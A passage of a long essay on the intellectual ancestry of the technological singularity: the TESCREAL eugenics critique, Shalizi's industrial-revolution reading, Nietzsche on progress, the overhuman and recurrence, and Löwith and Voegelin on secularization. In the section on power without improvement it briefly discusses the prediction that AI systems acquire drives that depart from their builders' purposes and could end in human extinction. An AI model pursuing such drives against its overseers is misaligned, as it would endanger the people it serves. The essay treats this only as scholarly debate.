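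### The eugenics pedigree

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres proposed a very different ancestry. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and longtermists think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The full paper followed in April 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any mental task, is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

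*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the seven TESCREAL movements belong to a second wave of eugenics. The first wave began with Darwin's cousin Francis Galton, whose followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres link the movements to this wave because, they say, all are closely connected to transhumanism, which eugenicists developed. They add that the movements share members, hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse, and a preoccupation with IQ. As evidence that old prejudices survive, they quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist whose claims about race and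 intelligence they regard as scientific racism.

Julian Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics. Huxley, a British biologist, gave transhumanism its name, which Hughes dates to the 1920s, the University of Fribourg to 1951 and Bostrom to 1957. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Fribourg text reports that in 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that it was making the human stock worse. Bostrom's history discusses eugenics, including the forcible sterilisation of some 64,000 people by American states, but when it introduces Huxley it mentions his work for UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund and not his eugenics. Huxley is an ancestor by the standard applied to Bacon and Condorcet, because proponents cite him, and Gebru and Torres are right to add his eugenics to the account.

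The pedigree is much less convincing for the singularity itself. Butler, Turing and Good developed the idea of machines that surpass people without drawing on Huxley's transhumanism. Good did assume, as eugenicists did, that one mind can be more intelligent than another, but people also assume this from ordinary experience, such as playing chess against a stronger opponent. An argument about whether machines can design better machines doesn't depend on IQ scores.

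Hughes had conceded part of this history in 2012, long before the acronym existed, when he called eugenics the most influential "bioutopian" movement of its time. But he said that nearly all present transhumanists reject state control over reproduction and look instead to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who wanted people to choose their own traits. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, later replied to Gebru and Torres in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They want the left to have its own futurism, and in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) they discussed the faults of the acronym and the limits of "bourgeois futurism". As evidence that such a left exists, Hughes had his surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, in which left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians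 by two to one. An ancestry that includes Bernal and Haldane is hard to describe as simply right-wing, but that doesn't make it free of eugenics, which, as Bostrom notes, many on the left supported in the early twentieth century.

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label picks out something. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. To a medieval peasant, Republicans and Democrats would also seem to have a lot in common. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these views as holding them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan also argues that Torres, who has called for an end to economic growth and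 technological innovation, has a utopia too, and that it is vaguer than the ones Torres criticizes.

That last point may embarrass Torres, but it has no bearing on where transhumanism came from, and Brennan says almost nothing about eugenics. The complaint about lumping people together is a stronger objection. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AI hold none of these beliefs, but say that the ideologies still drive the race. Testing this requires knowing whether Altman or Musk would have built AI anyway for money, power or curiosity, which can't be learned by tracing where the ideas came from.

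Torres's view of this inheritance has changed. In a 2009 article published under the name Philippe Verdoux, which Hughes discusses in his 2010 essay, Torres attacked transhumanists' faith in progress, arguing that they picked out the good trends and that people in earlier societies may have been just as happy. But Torres still defended transhumanism, saying that trying to give up technological development would be more dangerous.

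Other writers still use the eugenic pedigree. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on it to argue that the humanity AI safety researchers want to save does not really include Black people. This is a serious charge about present priorities, so the best evidence for it would be what researchers study and whom their systems harm. Whether it is true does not depend on Huxley's membership in the Eugenics Society.

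Intellectual ancestries are also easy to construct. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own distrust of progress to Catholic and royalist polemics against Calvinism. The post labels their ideology with an acronym more than twice as long as TESCREAL, and the first commenter asked whether it was satire.

### Shalizi's singularity in the past

"The Singularity has happened," Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post he calls a "semi-crank pet notion". He identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918. In his view, science fiction places a pale mirage of it in the future. He lists six features of the singularity and finds all of them in that period.

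The first is exponential growth in technology that not even a genius can extrapolate far ahead. The nineteenth century fits this description well. Steam engines helped to make better steam engines. The ironmaster John Wilkinson bored accurate cylinders for James Watt, and one of Watt's first engines then powered a Wilkinson furnace. Prediction also proved difficult. Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people near subsistence, but within two or three generations his own country had escaped that fate.

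Shalizi's second item, a disorienting transformation of human life, is the easiest to accept. By 1851 most people in England and Wales lived in towns, which had never been true of a large country before. But in 1918 most of the world's people still worked the land, so the change was far from complete.

The next of these older ideas is the annihilation of space and time. The telegraph came close to achieving this for messages. News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by ship, but only minutes by cable after 1866. Passengers still needed most of a week, and nobody escaped death, the constraint of time that matters most to Kurzweil.

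Shalizi also claims that people embraced a fusion of humanity and machines, but this is his weakest claim. Factory workers did have to keep pace with their machines, but Marx and Engels protested that the worker became an appendage of the machine, and the Luddites smashed machines. A few artists before the First World War did celebrate a union of flesh and metal, though they could not achieve one.

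The fifth item is the creation of vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people. Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies, which he calls "the coldest of all cold monsters", borrowing Nietzsche's phrase for the state. A market combines more knowledge than any trader has, and it can ruin people without anyone intending it. But Shalizi himself says that these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge thought superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity, and Good's argument depends on machines that can design. A bureaucracy meets neither condition, except through the people who work in it.

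The systems' relentless drive to expand comes last. The history of the European empires supports this. Britain, for example, fought a war from 1839 to 1842 to keep China open to its trade, including opium. Shalizi knows that "drive" is a loose word for something without purposes. Ministers and merchants made these decisions, and some of their colleagues opposed them.

The industrial revolution matches accelerating change closely and Vinge's core claim about unpredictability fairly well, so Shalizi can say that the world has already been through one transformation as large as those Kurzweil describes. It doesn't match the intelligence explosion Good described, because people did all the inventing.

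His suggestion, qualified with a "perhaps", that the prediction is really a memory of past upheaval is harder to assess. It fits Kurzweil, whose curve of computing power goes back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 American census, but it fits Vinge less well, since he compared the singularity to the rise of humankind and not to the age of steam. Projecting a past upheaval forward also isn't obviously a mistake. Someone in 1750 who denied that life could change beyond recognition within a few generations would have been wrong, even though nearly all of recorded history supported them.

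## Nietzsche on progress, and what both sides take from him

Shalizi borrowed "the coldest of all cold monsters" from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, by the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Other writers on the singularity have taken much more from the book. Enthusiasts draw on the overhuman (*Übermensch*, also translated as "overman" or "superhuman"), whom the prophet Zarathustra presents as a goal beyond present humanity. Critics cite the last human, a contented creature without any goals, who appears a few pages later. Both groups can draw on Nietzsche because he spent much of his career attacking the belief in progress while urging people to become greater than they were.

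### Progress in Nietzsche's books, 1874 to 1888

Nietzsche first attacked the idea of progress at length in an 1874 essay, "On the Uses and Disadvantages of History for Life". His main target was Eduard von Hartmann, whose popular *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) described all of history as a single "world-process". Hartmann thought existence contains more pain than pleasure. He believed the process would end when humanity understood this well enough to stop willing, which would redeem the world from existence, and that until then everyone should devote themselves to the process. Nietzsche pretended to read the book as a brilliant parody, and offered to vote with the majority for the world to end at midnight the following Saturday.

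Nietzsche also objected that people who believe in a world-process tend to think it has been leading up to them. He joked that Hegel had found the summit of world history in his own existence in Berlin. Nietzsche thought such believers also come to worship success, because they regard whatever happened as a necessary step. He answered that virtue often consists in resisting what happens, and that Raphael's early death was an outrage, whatever its supposed place in history. His last objection was that the process requires nothing of anybody except to go on living and reading the newspapers as before. He concluded that humanity's goal can't lie at its end but "only in its highest examples".

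Kurzweil's six epochs are open to the first of these objections, because they place his readers just before the great change. But if history has turning points, some people must live near them, so Kurzweil's flattering position in his own scheme is a reason to check his evidence rather than reject it.

Four years later Nietzsche was much friendlier to progress. He dedicated *Human, All Too Human* (1878) to the memory of Voltaire, and in section 24 he argued that people can now consciously develop a new culture, where earlier cultures had grown unconsciously and by chance. He wrote that they can improve how people are born, fed and taught, and can manage the earth's economy as a whole. He thought progress was clearly possible, but called the belief that it must follow "over-hasty and almost nonsensical". In section 25 he argued that since no God directs the fate of the world, people have to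 set goals for the whole earth themselves, and that they may destroy themselves unless they first learn far more about what cultures need. He left this task to the great minds of the next century. Someone who worries about superintelligence today could accept nearly all of this.

By 1881, in *Daybreak*, Nietzsche had become more doubtful about humanity's prospects. Zaterka (2020), in *Nietzsche e o transhumanismo como sintoma do ideal ascético*, quotes section 49, where Nietzsche says that people once pointed to their divine origin as proof of their grandeur, until they found an ape standing in the way. Now they point to humanity's destination, which he thinks is equally useless. He says humanity can no more pass into a higher order than an ant or an earwig can rise to eternal life at the end of its time on earth.

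In section 12 of the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche warns historians not to explain how a thing began by what people use it for now. His main example is punishment, which people have used to prevent further harm, recover a debt, frighten others and celebrate the defeat of an enemy. The practice is older than these purposes. Someone with enough power repeatedly takes over an existing thing and gives it a new use, and its previous meaning fades. The history of a custom or an organ is therefore a series of takeovers, often unconnected with one another, rather than progress towards a goal. Nietzsche does allow for one kind of advance, growth in power. He adds that sacrificing the mass of humanity so that a single stronger kind of human being could flourish would count as one.

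In 1888, his last productive year, Nietzsche used the word "progress" with both approval and contempt. In *Twilight of the Idols*, under the heading "Progress in my sense", he describes an ascent to a high, free and even terrible naturalness, and gives Napoleon as an example. A few pages earlier, he defines modern progress as going step by step further into decadence. In section 4 of *The Antichrist*, written shortly afterwards, he calls progress "merely a modern idea, that is, a false idea", and rates the Europeans of his day far below those of the Renaissance. He thinks higher types do appear, but as lucky accidents in many times and cultures, and he calls them a kind of overhuman compared with humanity as a whole.

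Nietzsche never thought progress was inevitable in any of these books, but his idea of what counted as better changed. In 1878 he meant healthier and better educated people in a sensibly managed world, which Condorcet could have recognised as progress. By 1888 he meant rare and powerful individuals, and by that standard the spread of comfort and equality was a decline. He never gave up the hope that people would take deliberate charge of their own development, so a critic who quotes only section 4 of *The Antichrist* misleads readers about his views.

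### The last human

Zarathustra describes the last human to a crowd in a market square, hoping to disgust them. The last humans live longest. They keep warm, work because it is entertaining, and take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. Everyone wants the same things, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. "We have invented happiness," they say, and they blink. The crowd is delighted and begs Zarathustra to turn them into last humans.

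One can build an argument against the singularity from this scene. The first premise is that humanity rises only if people become capable of higher aims and greater achievements, which comfort, safety and long life don't provide by themselves. The second is that the singularity offers only comfort, safety and long life. If both are true, everything promised of the singularity could come true without raising humanity.

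The second premise is true of only some of the promises, such as Moravec's "comfortable tribalism" and the mansions with robotic servants. Michael Zimmerman (2011), in *Last Man or Overman?*, agrees that less suffering and more widespread happiness are the last human's goals. But he points out that most transhumanists also want greater aesthetic, moral and athletic abilities, and that some want to make the whole universe conscious. That ambition may be flawed, but it doesn't share the last human's complacency.

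This criticism applies more to Good's argument than to Kurzweil's hopes. If an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, machines may do everything great from then on, while people live comfortably on the results and become what Nietzsche called the last human. Kurzweil answers that people will merge with the machines and so share in what they achieve, but Good's argument doesn't guarantee this.

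The first premise is a judgement about what matters, and Nietzsche doesn't try to prove it. He expects the reader to find the last human contemptible, but the crowd in his own story does not. The parents of a child who has just recovered from leukaemia may reasonably not care whether humanity has risen. Nietzsche can reply that a whole civilisation devoted to relieving such suffering would have nothing left to live for, but this is a psychological prediction, and his only evidence for it is his description.

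### The ascetic ideal

In the third essay of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche asks why saints, priests and philosophers have so often honoured poverty, humility and chastity. His answer is the ascetic ideal, which devalues bodily life in favour of a higher or truer world. The ascetic priest tells people who suffer that this life is only a bridge to another one, and that their suffering is a punishment for their own guilt. This teaching gives their pain a meaning, which Nietzsche thinks people need even more than relief, and turns them against their own bodies and instincts.

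Critics argue that the ascetic ideal condemns bodily, mortal life by comparing it with a better existence elsewhere, and that Moravec and Kurzweil make the same comparison when they complain about slow, perishable brains and look forward to living as software. In their view, people make this comparison because they can't bear life as it is, and making it leaves them worse at living. They conclude that the wish to leave the body repeats a Christian wish and shares its fault.

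Babette Babich, in *Nietzsche's Post-Human Imperative*, calls transhumanism "the latest and maybe not even the best" version of the ideal. In her account, transhumanists want life without its trouble, mess and limits, as in a video game or a film where nobody is ill and death is reversible. Luciana Zaterka makes a similar argument about suffering. She takes Zarathustra's call for people to overcome themselves to mean surpassing their weaknesses, not abolishing them, and he says that anyone who creates must suffer and change a great deal. Transhumanists, she argues, condemn the present in favour of a future that will redeem it, and put biotechnology and AI in the place of God.

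Stefan Sorgner, a German philosopher and transhumanist, replies that most transhumanists can't hold the ascetic ideal, as Zamosc (2021) reports in *Joyful Transhumanism*. Sorgner says that the ideal aims at another world and an immaterial immortality, whereas most transhumanists are naturalists who believe in only one world and think that minds are thoroughly embodied. Gabriel Zamosc answers that a person can believe the body is everything and still despise it. Zarathustra warns a young man about libertines, who seem to celebrate the body but are secretly weary of it, and Zamosc sees something similar in Kurzweil's impatience with death and biological limits.

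Sorgner is right that transhumanists who want better bodies are not longing for heaven. But Moravec imagined a mind that eventually has no body, which shows that people can still want to escape the body after they stop believing in a soul. The argument is therefore fairly good against uploading, weaker against seeking longer and healthier lives, and irrelevant to Good, who didn't describe anyone leaving a body.

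Even against uploading, the argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. A person may want to outlive the body because life is so good that eighty years of it seem too few. Zimmerman notes that Silicon Valley's engineers are not inclined to live ascetically, which is some evidence that they don't hate pleasure. The claim that suffering is necessary for greatness is at best true of some suffering. Nietzsche moved between Switzerland, Italy and the French Riviera in search of a climate that would ease his headaches and eye trouble. In January 1889 he collapsed in Turin, and he spent his last eleven years unable to write. Creators would lose nothing if suffering of that kind could be prevented. Zimmerman goes further and asks why people couldn't engineer courage, creativity and compassion directly, without the torments. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but Nietzsche's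 observation that past creators suffered can't show that it isn't.

Nietzsche also says that science continues the ascetic ideal. In the passage Zaterka quotes from section 25 of the third essay, he writes that both rest on the same overestimation of truth, and that nobody can fight one without also questioning the other. In his view, scientists don't ask whether truth is worth every sacrifice, and they give up comforting beliefs for it as monks gave up comfort. This makes the ideal too broad to count against the singularity specifically, since it would also cover geology and Nietzsche himself, who says in the same essay that godless seekers of knowledge like him still take their fire from an ancient faith in truth.

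### Eternal recurrence and the final state

In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche imagines a demon who tells you that you will have to live your life again innumerable times, with every pain and every joy in the same order. He asks whether you would curse the demon or call it a god. Nietzsche is using eternal recurrence, the idea that everything that happens will return identically and without end, here as a test of how people feel about their lives. Someone who puts up with the present only because they expect the singularity in 2045 would struggle to welcome the demon's news.

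In his notebooks, Nietzsche also argues that recurrence is true, and part of his argument is directed against the idea that history has a final state. He reasons that if past time is infinite and the world could reach a final state, it would have reached one already. But the world is still changing, so it never will. He adds that the world contains a finite amount of force, which can form only a finite number of arrangements, so in infinite time the arrangements must repeat.

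Hartmann had used nearly the same thought to argue that the world-process must have had a beginning, because in an infinite past every possible development would already have happened. Nietzsche mocked this argument in 1874. In the 1880s he accepted that an infinite past rules out development towards a goal, but he still held that the past was infinite, so he rejected the goal.

Neither man knew whether the past is infinite. Astronomers have since found that the universe has been expanding for about 13.8 billion years, but whether anything came before that is an open question. Recurrence doesn't follow from finite force either. The sociologist Georg Simmel gave a counterexample in 1907. Three wheels turn on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, and the marks start in line. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns at 1/π times the speed of the first. The first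 two marks return to their starting places together whenever the first wheel has made a whole number of turns, *n*. The third wheel has then made *n*/π turns, which is never a whole number because π is irrational. The three marks therefore never all return to their starting places at the same time.

Paul Loeb, an American philosopher who takes recurrence literally, replies that later scholars have shown that Simmel's refutation begs the question. A defender of recurrence can say that Simmel assumes wheels with infinitely many possible positions, which is just what Nietzsche denied. Loeb also mentions Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890. But Poincaré proved only that certain confined mechanical systems will almost always come back as close as you like to their starting state, not that they return exactly. An expanding universe also may not be confined in the required way.

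If Nietzsche was right even so, his argument would refute Hartmann's redemption and Teilhard's Omega Point. It would also rule out Kurzweil's hope of unlimited growth, since every gain would eventually be lost and made again. But machines could still overtake people in 2045, as predicted, and in the corresponding year of every other cycle.

### Who may claim the overhuman

Zarathustra calls the human being "a rope over an abyss", stretched between the animal and the overhuman, and says people are great because they are a bridge and not a goal. According to Zimmerman, many Singularitarians regard the overhuman as a forerunner of their own goal. Max More quoted part of the speech in his 1994 essay "On Becoming Posthuman", which described humanity as a temporary stage in evolution.

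The image of the rope is awkward for people who want to move quickly. Soon after Zarathustra's speech, a tightrope walker sets out above the market square, a jester leaps over him, and the walker falls to his death. Zamosc reads the scene as a warning that rushing the crossing will ruin both humanity and the ideal. Yudkowsky's early plan to hasten the singularity would be a good example of such rushing, and he later came to think so himself.

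Bostrom set off the scholarly dispute in 2005 with a few sentences in his history of transhumanism. He wrote that Nietzsche meant the personal growth and cultural refinement of exceptional individuals, not technological transformation. In his view, transhumanists have at least as much in common with the English utilitarian John Stuart Mill, because they value individual liberty and care about the welfare of all humans and other sentient beings. He therefore saw only "surface-level similarities" between transhumanism and Nietzsche.

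Carollo (2022), in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, reports Sorgner's view that Bostrom also wanted to keep transhumanism away from Nietzsche's reputation as the favourite philosopher of the Third Reich. That may be so, but Bostrom's stated reason is enough by itself. Carollo quotes a late passage in which Nietzsche looks forward to "the higher breeding of humanity" together with the merciless destruction of everything degenerate. Anyone who cares about everyone's welfare disagrees substantially with Nietzsche on this.

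Sorgner answered Bostrom in 2009 by arguing that Nietzsche and the transhumanists both regard human nature as unfinished and changeable, and both respect science. In Nietzsche's view all beings strive for power, so it is in their interest to enhance themselves. Nietzsche expected this enhancement to come mainly from education, but Sorgner considers education and genetic enhancement "structurally analogous procedures", since both can change a person deeply and lastingly. He concludes that Nietzsche would probably have accepted genetic enhancement too. Sorgner's best point is that Nietzsche offers a reason to want posthumans to exist, which transhumanists seldom do. Nietzsche's reason is that the overhuman gives life on earth a meaning for people who no longer believe in another world.

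Babich attacks the analogy between enhancement and education. Nietzsche wrote that there are no educators, which she takes to mean that people have to educate themselves and cannot buy the result as an upgrade. She compares the transhumanist to a customer who wants the latest phone (then the iPhone 4S) but worries that a better one is about to come out. In her view, enhancement serves self-preservation and self-advancement, while Nietzsche's self-overcoming means going beyond the self one is anxious to keep. If everyone bought the same improvements, humanity would become more uniform rather than higher.

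This is a good objection to the idea that buying an implant makes someone an overhuman, but a weaker one to using an implant, because a pupil with a better memory would still have to do the learning. Goethe, whom Nietzsche admired, had the help of a private tutor and a rich father. Babich also says that the singularity is about not dying, which is true of Kurzweil but hardly of Vinge, who thought that it might kill everyone. She compares Vinge's lecture to a sales pitch because he assumes that somebody will invent superhuman intelligence and then moves quickly to the consequences. He did leave out most of the details, but he also named four possible routes and said what would show that he was wrong, which is unusual in a sales pitch.

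Horvath and Lovász (2025), in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, base their case on *amor fati*, the love of fate. Nietzsche wanted to see what is necessary in things as beautiful, and to be someone who only says yes. Horvath and Lovász argue that nobody can love fate and also set out to abolish suffering, chance and biological limits. They accuse Sorgner of quoting selectively, above all from the portrait of Goethe in *Twilight of the Idols*. He likes the sentence in which Goethe creates himself, but leaves out the "joyful and trusting fatalism" with which Goethe accepts the whole of reality. Nietzsche never rejected technological enhancement, but they don't think Sorgner can treat Nietzsche's silence as approval.

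Horvath and Lovász are right about Goethe and about the silence. But if loving fate meant leaving things alone, as their main argument requires, Nietzsche could not have tried to overturn two thousand years of Christian morality. Someone who loves fate can regard his own efforts as part of it, and an engineer could do the same. They also quote a passage from *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) that counts against their argument, in which Nietzsche wants future philosophers to end the "gruesome rule of chance and nonsense" that has passed for history. They admit that its transhumanist and eugenic implications are hard to avoid. And when they say that Nietzsche did not believe in progress, they overlook *Human, All Too Human*, in which he held that conscious progress was possible and wanted to carry the banner of the Enlightenment further.

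More's claim to kinship with Nietzsche is different because he can report what he read. Carollo quotes him as saying that Nietzsche's ideas influenced his thinking and so led to his essay on transhumanism and his Extropian principles. Carollo rightly concludes that influence doesn't require agreement. Many liberals have learned from Nietzsche, who despised liberalism, so Bostrom's list of disagreements can't show that More learned nothing from him. More's statement is direct testimony of influence, which is missing for Hegel and Fedorov. But it concerns transhumanism, particularly the Extropian version, and Good's argument about machine design doesn't draw on the overhuman.

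Carollo also says that Nietzsche prepared the ground for transhumanism by destroying the belief in a fixed human nature. Darwin has a stronger claim to having destroyed that belief. Twenty years before Nietzsche wrote about the overhuman in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Samuel Butler drew from Darwin's theory the idea that machines would succeed humanity.

Loeb thinks that More and Sorgner both leave out the essential part, eternal recurrence. More considers it bizarre metaphysics that contradicts progress and is happy to keep the overhuman without it, while Sorgner says that the two ideas are logically separable. Loeb replies first that recurrence allows any amount of progress within each cycle. Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a stone uphill for ever, does get it to the top every time. Recurrence excludes progress from one cycle to the next, but nobody will be there to notice its absence.

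Loeb then argues that transhumanists need eternal recurrence. They want to replace blind natural selection with deliberate choice, but natural selection produced the values that guide their choices, so they never escape chance. If time is circular, though, the future also lies in the past. Loeb reads *Zarathustra* as the story of a man who learns to remember his future and leaves messages in memory for his younger self. The will can then help shape the past that shaped it, which Loeb calls backward-willing. In this way, the eventual overhuman helps inspire its own creation.

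The problem about values is real, and it doesn't depend on any theory of time. People who want to design their successors will use preferences that evolution gave them, and they may pass on the faults in those preferences. But backward-willing doesn't solve this problem. Zamosc points out that, by Loeb's own account, it can't change anything that happened, so a person who regrets an action would discover that he had sent himself a warning that made no difference. A closed loop wouldn't free anyone from chance either, since the loop as a whole would be just as accidental. Loeb mentions a more modest answer, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover takes from Otto Neurath. Just as sailors can rebuild their boat at sea using the best of its parts, people can use some of their inherited values to correct others, as they did when they turned against slavery.

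Loeb has another, cleverer argument for taking recurrence literally. If time does not repeat, then someone who longs for their life to return is longing for a world that doesn't exist, as the Christian does. Most scholars treat recurrence only as an ideal of affirmation, so by Loeb's argument they credit Nietzsche with an ideal that denies life. But your answer to the demon's question can reveal how you feel about your life even if time doesn't repeat. You can want to live your life again, just as you can want to hear a piece of music again, without denying that it ends.

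Much of this dispute is about whether the overhuman is a new species. Loeb says that the word always means a future species descended from ours, which would bring it close to the posthuman. Zamosc thinks it means a spiritually superior type of human being, an ideal that people can never fully reach, so they will always remain a bridge to it. Zarathustra's talk of worms, apes and humans supports Loeb's reading, but Nietzsche's later remarks support Zamosc's. In section 3 of *The Antichrist* he says that his problem is not what should succeed humanity in the order of living beings but what type of human being people should cultivate, and in *Ecce Homo* he ridicules the "scholarly oxen" who had read the overhuman as a Darwinian idea. A superintelligent machine fits either reading less well than an enhanced person would, because Zarathustra asks his listeners what they have done to overcome themselves,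 and building a machine to replace them would not count.

Zimmerman is the least troubled by these objections. He sets out those about death, suffering and the conquest of nature, but he can also imagine Nietzsche coming to accept the idea of posthumans "with an enormous laugh". Zarathustra told his followers to find their own way, so Nietzsche could hardly complain if they did. Zimmerman concludes that it doesn't matter whether Nietzsche would have approved, since his name mainly gives the project intellectual cover and panache. The same applies to critics who use his name, because if leaving the body is a mistake, it would be one even if Nietzsche had recommended it.

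### Power without improvement

Nietzsche usually argues against people who believe that history is heading somewhere good. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that machines will become far more capable than people, and they expect this to end in human extinction. Good also predicts such machines, but his argument doesn't depend on whether they would be an improvement. Most of what Nietzsche wrote about progress, such as his point that a more comfortable life isn't a higher one, therefore doesn't apply to these predictions.

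Nietzsche denied that history follows a necessary course, an objection that applies to anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable. But Vinge expected it because countries compete, not because of a law of history. To answer Vinge, a critic has to show that governments or companies could agree to stop.

The account of takeovers in the *Genealogy* even gives the pessimists some support. Nietzsche says that a thing's original purpose is a poor guide to what it will later serve, because a stronger power can always turn it to new ends. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much the same of the drives that AI systems acquire in training. Readers who accept Nietzsche's view of history therefore have no reason to trust that machines will keep to the purposes people built them for, though the resemblance isn't evidence about AI.

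His criticism has more force against people who infer value from power. In *Twilight of the Idols* he objects to Darwin that the weak keep defeating the strong, because they are more numerous and cleverer. He regards intelligence there largely as a weapon that the weak develop out of need. So he would not accept that a mind is higher merely because it is more intelligent or has won. In *The Antichrist* he does define the good as whatever increases power, but he means power in human beings, and a machine that took all power away from them would not obviously be good.

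The same objection applies to the utilitarians Hendrycks describes, if they think people should make way for AI because it will be greater than humans. In 1874 Nietzsche mocked people who say yes to every power, whether a government, public opinion or a majority, as soon as history seems to be on its side. Someone can fully agree with him and refuse to welcome such AI, yet still expect it to arrive.

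## Secularization: whether a modern idea can be a religious one in disguise

Critics who say that the idea of the singularity descends from Christianity can seldom cite a letter or footnote that proves it. Many rely instead on the secularization thesis, a general theory that a modern idea may be a religious idea in secular form even when the people who believe it are atheists. If the thesis is right, the lack of such documents hardly matters, because the idea could have spread through the culture as a whole. Philosophers developed the thesis and the main objections to it in a mid-twentieth-century debate about progress.

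### Löwith on progress and salvation

The German philosopher Karl Löwith gave the thesis its classic form in *Meaning in History* (1949). He worked backwards from the nineteenth century to the Bible to find the source of the belief that history as a whole has a direction. He concluded that modern philosophies of history are Christian in origin, though anti-Christian in effect.

He set out the steps in a shorter paper, *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*. The meaning of events isn't evident from the events themselves. Someone who thinks that wars and inventions have a larger meaning must suppose that they lead to a goal, and a future goal exists only for people who expect and hope for it. The Greeks had no such expectation. They took the regular movements of the heavens as their model and thought that states rise and fall in much the same way. Even Polybius, who told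 the story of Rome's rise to world power, admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would one day meet the same fate.

The Hebrew prophets, and the Christians after them, believed in a single history with a single fulfilment. Löwith argued that modern thinkers dropped God from this history but still expected its fulfilment. In 1681 Bishop Bossuet wrote a history of the world as directed by providence, ending with Charlemagne. Voltaire began his own history in 1756 where Bossuet had stopped, and put human will and reason in place of God's. Löwith wrote that people who hope for a better world are still Jews and Christians, "however little we may think of ourselves in those ...".

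Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot from Calabria, is an important link in his chain. Augustine had taught Christians not to look for a perfected age within history, but Joachim did, and he divided history into three ages to match the Trinity. Nyirkos (2025) explains in *Historical periodization, the end of history, and the future of transhumanism* that people lived under law in the age of the Father and under grace in the age of the Son. In the coming age of the Spirit they would understand God directly, and the most advanced would no longer need priests or books. Joachim's followers expected this third age in 1260. They allowed the second age 42 generations of thirty years each, which makes 1,260 years and matches the 1,260 days mentioned in the Book of Revelation.

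Löwith traced Joachim's influence to Hegel, Marx and the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who divided history into three stages of his own. Nyirkos accepts much of this but warns that some parallels are obviously exaggerated, since a writer can divide time into past, present and future without learning it from Joachim. The same caution applies to the likeness Nyirkos finds between Joachim's ages and Kurzweil's six epochs.

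Löwith's last step is the weakest. Even if Jews and Christians were the first to think that all history has a goal, and the Greeks had no such idea, it doesn't follow that Condorcet or Kurzweil got it from Judaism or Christianity. People who had watched knowledge grow for several generations could have reached it on their own. Löwith himself preferred the Greek view of endless cycles, and thought Christians and believers in progress had both been wrong to leave it.

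### Voegelin's phrase and its use for AI

Eric Voegelin, who fled Vienna in 1938, turned a similar history into an accusation. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), he argued that Christianity places the fulfilment of history beyond history, where nobody can reach it by effort or be certain of it, and that many people find this uncertainty hard to bear. Joachim relieved it by giving a perfected age a date within history, and later movements dropped God and tried to build that age themselves. Voegelin called this immanentizing the eschaton, which means bringing the last thing ("eschaton" in Greek) into the world. He blamed such attempts for the totalitarian movements of his time. In the 1960s, young American conservatives adopted his warning as a slogan, "Don't immanentize the eschaton!"

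Writers on AI use the phrase for several purposes. VoegelinView's *technological religions* applies it to Kurzweil, who expects human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045 and says this will deepen people's awareness. Gilman used it after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, adding that company heads describe their missions in messianic terms, which lets Altman and Amodei appear as prophets and Musk as something closer to a god. First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* uses it from a Christian perspective, arguing that the real singularity was the incarnation, when heaven and earth met in Christ, and that any attempt to engineer a replacement will fail catastrophically.

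The religious version is the most consistent of these. Voegelin thought that people go wrong by looking within history for something that exists only beyond it, so his complaint assumes that there is something beyond it. A secular critic who accuses people of "immanentizing the eschaton" needs another reason to call the attempt a mistake. A hope that first appeared in scripture can still be fulfilled. Isaiah promised a new world in which no infant would live only a few days, and doctors have since brought most of the world much closer to that. A loose reading of Voegelin would extend his complaint even to vaccination campaigns.

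His warning makes more sense when applied to people who expect a perfect, final state and will sacrifice others to reach it. The utilitarians Hendrycks warns about nearly fit that description.

### Blumenberg's three conditions

Hans Blumenberg made the most thorough reply to the secularization thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). He began by separating two uses of the word "secularization". It can describe a decline, as when villagers owe fewer duties to the church than their grandparents did. It can also be used to make a stronger claim that explains one thing by another, such as that the capitalist's respect for business success is an altered form of the Calvinist's certainty of salvation. Anyone who makes this second kind of claim needs to give some proof.

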